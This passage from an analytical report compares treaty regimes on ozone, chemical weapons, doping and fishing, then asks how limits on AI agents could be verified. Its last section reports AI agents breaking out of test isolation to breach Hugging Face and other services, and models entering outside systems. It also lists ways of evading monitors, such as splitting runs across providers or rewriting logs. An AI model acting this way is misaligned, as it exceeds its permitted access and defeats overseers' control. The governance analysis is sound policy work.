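| 2003 | 10,070 tonnes | World Fishing |
| 2004 | 2,622 tonnes | World Fishing |
| Since 2016 | Less than 250 tonnes a year on average | COLTO |

The estimates cover different areas and use different methods. CCAMLR has not published official estimates since 2010, and COLTO's members have an interest in a clean reputation. These problems cannot explain all of such a large decline, but catch documents were only one of its causes. France and Australia arrested 18 ships between 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 several countries chased another, the *Viarsa 1*, for 7,200 kilometres. The last known poaching ships stopped only after the activist group Sea Shepherd pursued them and Interpol circulated alerts. All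 have since sunk or been arrested.

Success in reducing illegal fishing also made poaching more tempting. According to CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme*, the price of toothfish rose from around $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s to around $30, partly because less illegal fish reached the market. That raised the value of a 200-tonne cargo from about $1 million to about $6 million.

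A similar scheme for Atlantic bluefin tuna, introduced in 2008, did better. Most of the illegal catch came from members' own ships exceeding their quotas. Hosch reports that the unreported catch fell from about double the legal limit to almost nothing. Japan bought some 90 per cent of bluefin tuna and began turning away shipments with suspicious papers, which left few other buyers for illegal fish. Toothfish had more buyers, and as late as 2014 CCAMLR suspected 23 countries of catching or trading it outside the scheme. The tuna scheme may not explain all of the fall in unreported catch, because other controls on the fishery began at about the same time and Japanese demand was shrinking.

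### Import bans on flag states

In the 1990s, tuna-fishing states tried banning imports from flag states. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) already required bluefin shipments to carry documents naming the flag state. ICCAT (1996) told members to ban bluefin imports from Belize and Honduras, citing significant exports recorded in these documents and sightings of the two countries' ships in the Mediterranean during the closed season. ICCAT also warned Panama that it would face a ban from 1 January 1998 unless it reformed (ICCAT (1996)).

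Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and the ban ended the following year. Belize held out longer. After ICCAT extended its ban to swordfish and bigeye tuna, Belize removed many offending ships from its register. Members lifted the bans in 2004, and Belize joined in 2005. When ICCAT banned Bolivian bigeye tuna in 2002, world imports of tuna from Bolivia fell by 99.7 per cent within a year.

A flag state earned little more than registration fees from these ships, so it had little reason to defend them. The owners earned much more from the fish, and the bans closed their best markets. The estimated number of large tuna longliners under flags of convenience fell from 248 in 1999 to about 30 in 2003. Some owners probably re-registered their ships in Taiwan, where many of them lived, and Taiwan's tuna exports rose as those of the banned states fell. That still brought the ships under a government with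 closer ties to their owners. Japan and Taiwan were also paying to reduce their fleets, so the bans were not the only cause of the decline.

The European Union has applied the idea to fish in general since 2010. It gives a yellow card, a formal warning, to countries that do too little against illegal fishing. If they do not improve, a red card bans imports of fish caught by their ships. *Economic impacts of the European Union carding system on global fish trade* (Kim and Lim, 2024) found that exports to the EU fell by an average of 23 per cent after a yellow card and 83 per cent after a red one, equivalent to the effects of tariffs of 5 and 43 per cent. *Effects of the EU's carding system for IUU fishing on its trading*, which covers 26 carded countries, also found that losses were largest under red cards, and that corrupt countries were less likely to get a card removed.

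Both studies measured trade, and neither shows whether illegal fishing declined. A country that sells a fifth of its fish to the EU would lose about 17 per cent of its exports under a red card, even if nobody else bought the rejected fish. Its ship owners can also change flags. The EU's auditors concluded in 2022 that its controls were only partially effective, because member states checked imports unevenly. Smugglers can bring fish in wherever checks are lenient. Le Billon and colleagues add that trade measures mostly target developing countries, while large fleets from richer countries may escape them or get around them more easily.

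### The ban on large driftnets

Fishing's closest parallel to a technology ban concerns large driftnets, which hang in the water like a curtain and entangle whatever swims into them. Some were more than 48 kilometres long, according to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989). In 1991 the United Nations called for a complete moratorium on their use on the high seas by the end of 1992.

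The resolution was not legally binding, but the United States threatened trade penalties. A 1987 American law had already linked driftnet fishing to possible bans on fish imports. A stronger 1992 law let the government impose sanctions on violating countries and keep their ships out of American ports. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which ran the main Pacific driftnet fleets, had agreed in 1991 to stop. According to EBSCO, the longest nets "all but disappeared from the North Pacific".

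The threat probably mattered, since all three sold a great deal to the United States. They were also under diplomatic pressure, and their fleets could switch to other gear, such as longlines for tuna. The ban was easier to check than a quota, because such a net on a ship far from land is strong evidence of a breach. Some fleets kept using driftnets, and a later UN resolution, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin summarises, still urged governments to punish their nationals for it.

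### What satellites find

Larger ships carry transmitters that broadcast their position to avoid collisions, and researchers use these signals to follow fishing fleets. Crews can switch the transmitters off, and many ships do not have to carry one. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) compared the signals with satellite images from 2017 to 2021 and found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Many of these vessels were around Africa and South and Southeast Asia.

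A ship that sends no public tracking signal may still be fishing legally. It may report to its own government through a private system, or fish in the waters of a country that does not require a public signal. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* covered almost 1.2 million square kilometres of the Pacific and Indian Oceans and found no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati.

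The researchers also estimated how many ships both methods missed. For example, if radar detects 80 of 100 broadcasting ships, it finds about 80 per cent of ships. If it also detects 40 silent ships, there are probably about 50 of them, including about 10 that radar missed. This assumes that radar detects silent ships as easily as broadcasting ones, which would not be true of a fleet of smaller boats.

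Better detection helps most when a port can act on it. A satellite image may show that a ship entered a closed area, but the owner loses nothing until someone identifies the ship and refuses its fish.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Governments can also stop subsidizing illegal fishing. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect on 15 September 2025, bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for unregulated fishing on the high seas, and for fishing overfished stocks unless measures are in place to rebuild them (World Resources Institute's *WTO Agreement to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Enters into Force* (2025)). Governments promise only to "exercise due restraint" when subsidizing ships that fly another country's flag, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fisheries Subsidies Agreement Why It Matters* (2025). A second agreement, on subsidies that help build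 oversized fleets, was still unsettled when the first took effect (Kanth, 2025, *Partial "Fish 1" enters into force amid uncertainty over "Fish 2"*).

The Cape Town Agreement on the safety of fishing vessels gained enough members in February 2026 to take effect a year later, MarineLink reports. It will give ports another reason to inspect large fishing ships, and could remove some of the savings from registering a ship in a country with lax rules. Hidden ownership remains a problem, and Evangelides (2026), in *The European Union Can Curb Illegal Fishing by Closing Vessel Registration Loopholes*, wants governments to make companies report who ultimately owns a ship, so that penalties still apply to the owner after the ship changes flag.

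### When a chokepoint works

The cost to a shipowner of being refused by a port depends on where else the fish can be sold. Suppose a ship carries fish that would be worth $2 million with proper papers. If one port refuses the fish and the next port that will take them is ten days further on, at a sailing cost of $10,000 a day, the owner loses $100,000, or 5 per cent of the cargo's value. If every nearby port refuses, the owner must sell to buyers who do not ask for papers. Certified toothfish once sold for 20 to 30 per cent more than uncertified fish, and a price gap of that size would cost the owner roughly $400,000. Illegal bluefin tuna has sold on European black markets for 85 per cent less than the market price. At that discount, the owner would lose $1.7 million.

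Ports can share blacklists so that a ship refused by one can't try the next with a clean record. These lists work best when they identify a ship by a permanent number on its hull, because its name and flag can change within days. They also need to include the cargo ships that carry fish for blacklisted vessels, or the catch will arrive under another ship's name.

Port controls also depend on port states being willing to turn ships away. Mauritius gave up significant income when it closed its ports to toothfish poachers, and some of that business moved to Asia. Ports therefore have a free-rider problem, since each would prefer that others turn ships away, though the problem may often be mild. A study of six ports found no discernible change in foreign ship movements at four of them after port controls began, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stronger Port Controls Do Not Hurt Revenue,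 Study Shows* (2024). Fishing grounds, processing plants and repair yards influenced most ships' choice of port more than lax inspections did. A remote port that earns most of its income from poachers would lose much more, and would probably refuse them only if it were compensated or its own trade were threatened.

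## Which conditions separated restraint that held from restraint that failed

Toothfish poaching fell sharply even though nobody had found a substitute for toothfish. This doesn't fit well with the most natural explanation of the ozone treaty's success, which is that CFCs had cheap substitutes and few producers, and outsiders could see whether countries kept to the limits. If these three conditions decide whether restraint lasts, they should also separate the successes from the failures in the other regimes.

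The table rates fifteen episodes, including the Kyoto Protocol. Weapons, drugs and extra fish have no real substitutes, so the second column shows how much is lost by doing without the restrained product or practice. "Dependence" means how much a defector needs the markets, ports, licences or competitions that others control. The ratings are rough, and some are open to dispute.

| Episode | Cost of doing without | Possible defectors | Visibility of violations | Dependence | Who bears the cost of punishing | Defector's power | Outcome |
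|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out | Low | Few firms | Medium | High | Almost nobody | Mixed | Held |
| Russian CFC factories, 1996–2000 | Low after aid | One state | High | Medium | Donors, who paid for closure | High | Held, five years late |
| CFC-11 in China, from 2012 | Low | Many firms | Low | Unclear | Chinese government | Low | Failed, then corrected |
| Methyl bromide | High | Many growers | High | Low | Nobody punished | Mixed | Delayed |
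| Declared chemical weapons | Low | Few states | High | Low | Nobody punished | High | Held, 11 years late |
| Syria under Assad | High | One state | High for attacks, low for stocks | Low | States using force | Low, but with a strong ally | Failed after partial disarmament |
| Chemical attacks attributed to Russia | Unclear | One state | Medium | Medium | States imposing sanctions | High | Failed |
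| Doping by individual athletes | High | Thousands | Low | High | Organisers, through scandal | Low | Failed in part |
| Russian state doping | High | One state | Low until insiders spoke | High | Sports bodies | High | Failed |
| British Columbia groundfish, after 2006 | High | About 200 boats | High | High | Mostly fishers | Low | Held |
| New England groundfish, 2000s | High | Nearly 3,400 boats | Medium | High | Government | Low | Failed |
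| Toothfish poaching | High | Dozens of ships | Medium | Medium | Coastal and port states | Low | Mostly held by 2016 |
| Bluefin tuna, after 2008 | High | Many ships | Medium | High | Japan | Mixed | Held |
| Large driftnets, after 1992 | Medium | Three main fleets | High | High | United States | Medium | Mostly held |
| Kyoto Protocol | High | Every industrial economy | High | High, but unused | The violator | High | Failed |

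### Testing the three conditions

Four episodes meet all three conditions: the CFC phase-out, the Russian CFC factories, the declared chemical weapons and the driftnets. Restraint held in all four, though two finished years late. Together, the conditions seem to be enough, but they are not all necessary. Restraint also held in the British Columbia, toothfish and bluefin tuna fisheries, where many boats could gain by cheating and had no cheap alternative.

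Whether restraint held depended a good deal on how much had to be given up. It held in four of the five episodes where doing without the technology was a small or moderate sacrifice, but in only three of the nine where the sacrifice was large. The one failure among those five was CFC-11 in China, where firms cheated in secret.

The number of possible defectors matters much less. Restraint held in four of the seven episodes with few possible defectors and in three of the eight with many. Governments can negotiate more easily with a handful of producers and inspect them more cheaply. But when the only defector is a state, it can order a laboratory to falsify its records or veto the sanctions against it. Unusually, the CFC producers expected to sell the replacements, which probably helped the treaty more than their small number did.

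Visibility of violations comes closest to being a necessary condition. Restraint failed wherever violations were hard to see, even in sport, where authorities can end a career but have a small chance of detecting doping. Deterrence also needs punishment, so restraint sometimes failed even when violations were visible. Under the Kyoto Protocol, detection was nearly certain, and everyone could see that the United States was outside it, but there was almost no penalty. In Syria, chemical attacks continued even as inspectors confirmed them.

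### What can make up for a missing condition

Having few buyers can make restraint enforceable, just as having few producers can. Japan bought most of the bluefin tuna, so its import checks covered ships that no patrol could have followed across the Atlantic. Toothfish had more buyers, and stopping the poachers took longer and also required arrests at sea.

Regulators can sometimes make hidden conduct visible, as British Columbia did by putting cameras on fishing boats whose discards had gone unseen. They can also pay for restraint, as the donors did when they funded the closure of the Russian CFC factories. Payment works best when the party being paid has little at stake. Probably no sum would have persuaded Assad to give up chemical weapons he thought he needed to survive.

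Nothing in the table was enough to restrain a powerful defector that had much to lose from restraint, and no episode shows outsiders forcing a great power to give up something it valued highly. The United States and Russia destroyed chemical weapons they had little use for, and other countries paid for Russia to close its CFC factories. Athletes and skippers are easier to exclude because nobody else depends on them for money.

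It also matters whether enforcers gain or lose by enforcing the rules. The import ban on CFCs protected members' firms from competition, and British Columbia's fishers paid for monitoring that protected the value of their quotas. A sports federation that excluded Russia lost sponsors and viewers, while other federations enjoyed the benefit.

These observations suggest instead that restraint held when outsiders could see violations and either giving up the technology meant losing little or someone had both the means and a reason to deny violators something they needed. New England's fishing regulators could withhold permits, but the penalties they imposed were worth about a fifth of the gains from cheating.

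### The Kyoto Protocol

Kyoto had no effective penalty for staying out, and a country that exceeded its cap had to impose the 30 per cent penalty on itself. Barrett points out that the violator could also fail again and carry the debt forward. A country that ignored a debt of 130 tonnes would owe 169 after one more period and about 220 after two, and nobody could make it comply. The penalty was also not legally binding. Making it binding would have required an amendment ratified by three quarters of the parties, and the amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it.

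The rules let other parties suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. But excluding a large seller would raise the price of permits, and excluding a large buyer would lower it. Either way, some countries that had complied would lose money and others would gain. Canada avoided possible suspension by giving notice in 2011 that it was leaving the treaty.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully between 2008 and 2012 formally complied. Nine of them emitted more than their limits and complied by using the treaty's "flexibility mechanisms", which include buying permits from other countries. Some of the permits on offer represented no new effort to reduce emissions. Russia's cap was its 1990 level of emissions, but by 2005 its economy had shrunk and changed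 so much that it emitted 29 per cent less than that. A country that bought these spare permits could meet its target without anyone reducing emissions.

Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the ozone treaty. The ozone treaty's cuts were permanent and eventually applied to every country, while Kyoto's lasted five years and applied only to industrialised ones. The ozone treaty also reduced leakage by limiting consumption as well as production. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the ozone treaty had cut greenhouse gases four times as much as Kyoto was meant to. He concedes that the ozone problem was easier, since ozone loss harms every country and replacing CFCs cost little compared with the damage they did.

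HFCs offer a closer comparison because both the Kyoto Protocol and the ozone treaty have covered them. Kyoto counted them together with carbon dioxide toward a single target, so a country could meet its target without cutting HFCs. In 2008 Barrett thought a separate agreement modelled on the ozone treaty might have controlled such industrial gases better. World use of HFCs has begun to fall since governments added them to the ozone treaty, which gives his view some support. But manufacturers also had better substitutes by then, and the trade ban on HFCs has yet to begin.

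### Managing violations or punishing them

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On compliance* that the focus on penalties is misplaced because governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They attribute most violations to ambiguous treaty text, a lack of staff or money to carry out the treaty, or required changes that take longer than expected. Four years after governments signed the ozone treaty, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries without the technical ability to collect the data.

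On this view, the remedies are clearer rules, practical help and more openness, backed by persistent questioning that leaves a violator without excuses. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. American drivers commonly exceed the limit by about ten miles an hour, and the police tolerate it because the roads still work. They also think scholars have "overestimated" the free-rider problem, since countries that gain enough from restraint will continue it even if others defect. They do not rule out coercion, and note that Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions.

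Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good record of compliance may mean only that the treaties required little, since governments choose what they sign. They give the example of two school orchestras that make equally few mistakes in concert, although one has cut its rehearsals by three quarters. That orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are useless.

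A treaty's "depth" can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In one model that uses this measure, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and each threatens to abandon the deal, temporarily or permanently, if the other cheats. The threatened punishment must last two periods to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, and even a permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the limit arises for a more general reason, which is that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen.

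Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared enforcement with behaviour change in fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and ten named specific sanctions or procedures. The agreements that had changed behaviour most also had the strongest enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. This does not establish that enforcement caused the change, because governments that already intended to act may have been more willing to accept penalties.

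Both sides cite oil tankers, which used to discharge oily ballast water at sea, as evidence. From 1954 a treaty limited the discharges, but nobody could measure them reliably, and they ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes stress that officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Both explanations are needed, because officials had to find an offending ship before they could detain it, and a warning alone might not have persuaded owners to pay for separate tanks.

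The four regimes give some support to both sides:

- **Ozone.** Downs and colleagues considered the treaty shallow because most of the early cuts came before ratification. That is a fair description of the 1980s, but not of the complete ban that followed. The missing reports look like incapacity, yet Mauritania found its figures within days when it was about to lose access to funding. Downs argues that capacity is partly a choice, since officials put more effort into what their superiors care about.
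- **Chemical weapons.** The parties managed the late destruction of declared stockpiles with new deadlines and visits, and it worked. Syria's hidden bombs were not a misunderstanding.
- **Doping.** Contaminated supplements cause real accidents, and the 2027 Code treats them more gently. Officials who swap urine samples at night know what they are doing.
- **Fishing.** Togo may have lacked the means to supervise its ships, but poachers chose its flag for that reason. One actor's incapacity was another's method of defecting, and training Togo's officials would have helped only until the owners picked a different flag.

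A much larger body of evidence favours enforcement. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a review of 224 studies, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Enforcement was the only feature negotiators could choose that showed potential to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness, according to Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*. But the review found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and shared norms than through long legal processes, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes describe.

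King and Sutinen warn that New England fishers' sense of duty weakens when cheats go unpunished, which suggests how the two views fit together. Help and persuasion may be enough for the majority, provided that somebody deals with the few who cheat on purpose. But Downs points out that if violators receive money, other governments may conclude that compliance is not urgent.

### Missing treaties and missing violations

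The orchestra problem also applies to the table. Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to fail, so attempts at restraint that looked hopeless never became treaties and are missing from it. Some treaties were obeyed but did not achieve their aim. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but whale populations crashed because the quotas were too high.

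Undiscovered violations are missing too. If one regime has 20 violations and detects half of them, and another has 100 and detects a tenth, both will report ten. Wasil and colleagues recount how defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which would otherwise have counted as compliance. Chayes and Chayes go further and call the general level of compliance "inherently unverifiable". A lack of punishments is also hard to interpret. The threat may have worked, as Barrett believes it did with the ozone trade ban, or nobody may have dared to carry it out, as some officials feared would happen with challenge inspections.

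Fifteen episodes are also too few to separate the effects of six conditions that often occur together. The CFC phase-out had cheap substitutes, few producers and a trade threat, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The episodes are not independent either, since Russia is a main actor in at least four. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can find a rule to fit them, and this concern applies to the rule about visibility and refusal proposed above.

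Cases where only one condition changed much would be better evidence. British Columbia's fleet before and after the cameras and the tankers before and after 1978 come close. In both, violations became easier to see and restraint improved, but other conditions changed too. British Columbia introduced tradable quotas at the same time as the cameras, and the tanker rules added the threat of detention as well as the tanks.

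## What outsiders can see of an AI agent's conduct

If restraint depends on visible violations, AI agents are a difficult case, because a deployer can break a limit by changing a setting.

### What a violation would look like

Suppose an agreement lets agents run for at most eight hours and requires a person to approve each purchase. A deployer can break it by setting the limit to 80 hours and switching off the approval step. Outsiders then have no gas to measure in the air and no ship to spot in a closed fishing area. The agent's website visits and orders leave traces, but each website or supplier sees only its own dealings with the agent and cannot tell how long the agent has been running or whether a person approved the order.

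Even an inspector with full access would find some limits easier to check than others. Running time can be counted, and permissions appear in the agent's configuration and in the record of the tools it used. A goal is harder to judge because its text may leave out what the deployer really wants. "Improve our sales" could mean one advertising campaign or a year of undercutting competitors. A deployer could also evade an eight-hour limit by starting ten runs in a row, each continuing from the notes of the last, so inspectors would have to add up the runs, as fisheries officers add up landings.

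Most detection methods in the four regimes have some counterpart for agents.

| Method | Closest precedent | What it would reveal | To whom | How a defector could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching data centres | Satellite images of ships | Amount of computing | Governments | Use few chips |
| Auditing provider logs | Cameras on fishing boats | Instructions, tools and running time | Providers and auditors | Use private hardware |
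| Agent identifiers | Numbers on ships' hulls | Who is responsible for an agent | Services the agent uses | Hide or borrow an identifier |
| Retained logs | Stored samples | Past violations | Later auditors | Falsify or delete entries |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders in Russian sport | Intent and concealment | Regulators or journalists | Tell very few people |
| Resident inspectors | Inspectors at chemical plants | A company's internal conduct | Inspectors, and the public if they may publish | Keep the work outside their remit |

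### Counting chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings, power and specialised chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments can learn the broad shape of another state's computing infrastructure without that state's help, but can't reliably learn what the infrastructure computes. A data centre that runs 10,000 agents for 80 hours each may use as much power as one that runs 100,000 agents for eight.

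Much of the research on verification concerns the training of large models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still run a finished model and send out text, but could not efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. This would do little to restrain agents, which only need a finished model.

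Another method is to account for computing time. The operator of a data centre lists what its chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the listed work to see whether the results match. They then check that the unexplained computing time is too little for a violation. If 1,000 chips run for 30 days, they provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the operator can explain 700,000 of those, the remaining 20,000 are far too few to train a leading model, but they could run an agent that needs eight chips for 104 days.

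### How soon verification could work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance alone, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. States could probably get around the hardware until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

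Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install special hardware in data centres and build a shared facility that both sides trust to check sensitive records without disclosing them. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, but think engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. Until then, inspectors visiting data centres could often make up for the missing technology.

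The proposals differ in how much agent activity they would cover. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a firm running one agent on eight chips would fall far below their threshold. Harack and colleagues want to include small data centres and the running of finished models, which would cover many agents. But they expect only limited verification of AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, even after five years.

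Another approach is to build the limit into the model. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but warned that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Such an agent would refuse a forbidden goal even with no inspector present, but a deployer able to retrain it might remove the refusal.

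### Provider logs

Many deployers rent a model that runs on its provider's computers. Every instruction and reply passes through the provider, which can log the stated goal, the tools and the time of each step. This makes agents easier to monitor, at least when the provider cooperates, than fishing boats, where a fish thrown overboard out of the camera's view leaves no record. A log of 10,000 steps, at 5 kilobytes of text each, would take up 50 megabytes, about as much as a minute of high-definition video. Software could read the whole log, so auditors would not be limited to a 10 per cent sample like the one British Columbia's reviewers watch.

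People would still have to sort real violations from false alarms. Suppose 1,000 runs out of a million break the limit, and the software flags 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the lawful runs. It would flag 900 violations and 9,990 lawful runs, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

Providers also have little reason to look for violations, since they usually earn more when their customers' agents run longer. A provider that sells an agent's running time and keeps the only record of it would be in much the same position as Carlos Rafael, who owned both the boats and the dealer. Outside auditors would avoid this conflict of interest, but they would have to read customers' business plans, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could one day examine sensitive material and disclose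 only the verdict.

The most serious gap is that a log covers only what passes through the provider. A deployer can divide a task among several providers, so that each sees only a short, harmless run. A deployer can also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own hardware, in which case only the deployer has a log. Scher and Thiergart propose securing a model's parameters inside a closely watched data centre so that every running copy can be monitored, but this is no longer possible once the developer has published the parameters.

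Auditors could also keep logs and re-examine them years later, as anti-doping laboratories do with athletes' stored samples. Better software might find violations that the first audit missed, or a whistleblower might tell auditors where to look. Repeated checks don't use up a log as they do a urine sample, but the log's owner can rewrite it, as someone did with the Moscow laboratory's database.

A provider could protect against this by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one character changes the code. The outside body could therefore detect later tampering without reading the log, but it could not tell whether the provider had falsified or left out entries from the start.

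### Identifying agents

An identifier would let a website or bank see which deployer is responsible for an agent, much as the number on a hull identifies a ship after it is renamed. This would help more with attributing misconduct than with detecting it. A shop that an agent defrauded would know whom to accuse, but it could not tell from the identifier what goal the agent had or how long it had been running. If many services reported their contacts with agents to a shared register, the register could show how long each agent had been active, but it would also contain a detailed record of the deployer's business.

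Early schemes for identifying agents are voluntary and mainly serve commerce. In October 2025 Visa introduced one, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, in which shopping agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from malicious bots. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST asked for public comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Neither requires deployers to register an agent's goal or running time.

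A deployer could evade such an identifier scheme by having its agent pass as a human visitor, use someone else's identifier or take a new one for each run. A ship's hull is expensive to replace, but software can be copied for almost nothing, so the identifier would have to be assigned to the deployer rather than the software. The scheme would also help only if services refused agents without identifiers.

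A useful register would have to describe the whole agent, not just the underlying model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, that tests of a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The deployer would also have to update the agent's entry after every important change.

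### What companies disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they broke out while trying to solve the test. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that by 22 July the company had acknowledged that two of its models were responsible. A week later, it said that the agents had also breached other services, according to *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other* (Moon, 2026).

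A technical report by OpenAI traces the problem to May, when agents began using an internal software store to communicate with each other. In early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. The report also concludes that the monitoring in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe. The company therefore had a suitable detection tool but was not using it where it was needed.

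Other disclosures followed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. British government testers reported a separate case.

These disclosures show that companies sometimes report serious failures in detail, but they are weak evidence that companies report everything. Each intrusion affected someone outside the company who might have noticed it and spoken up. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May stayed inside OpenAI's systems, where no outsider could have seen them. If a deployer lets an agent run for 80 hours instead of eight, there may be no victim to complain.

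The companies were also not admitting to breaking an agreement that carried fixed penalties. Russia reported its own failure to meet the CFC deadline when it could expect more time and financial help. An AI company might disclose less if reporting a violation meant losing access to customers or chips.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders exposed Russia's doping scheme after tests had failed to reveal it, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of AI agreement. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to use, but note that their success depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal the accomplices are. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 92 per cent if 50 people know, but less than 10 per cent if only two do.

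A secret training run on thousands of chips would probably involve dozens of people, but one engineer can widen an agent's permissions. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a company that breaks the limit as a matter of policy than a small team that does so once.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An inspector who works inside the company can look for violations that nobody reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

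Access for outside evaluators has grown during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. Later in the year, METR worked under more restrictive terms when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing.

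In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools, and that the company cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can still require them to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

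Redactions can leave readers with little to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers that evidence was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas scientists in any country can sample the air for CFC-11.

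OpenAI took on four evaluators in November, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Their work will include examining whether models try to undermine human control during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

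Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

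Anti-doping bodies are more independent of the athletes they test than AI evaluators are of the companies they assess. An athlete cannot choose the tester, restrict testing to agreed weeks or black out parts of the laboratory's findings. AI companies choose their own evaluators and have sought significant control over what those evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants.

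Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The 2027 Code similarly keeps people who run sports federations out of testing. Anti-doping bodies have conflicts of interest too, as WADA's funding and the Moscow laboratory showed. But they can ban an athlete, while the evaluators' main power is to publish what they find.

Anti-doping laboratories also have a list of banned substances to look for. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" this risk. Limits on running time or permissions would give evaluators something more definite to check.

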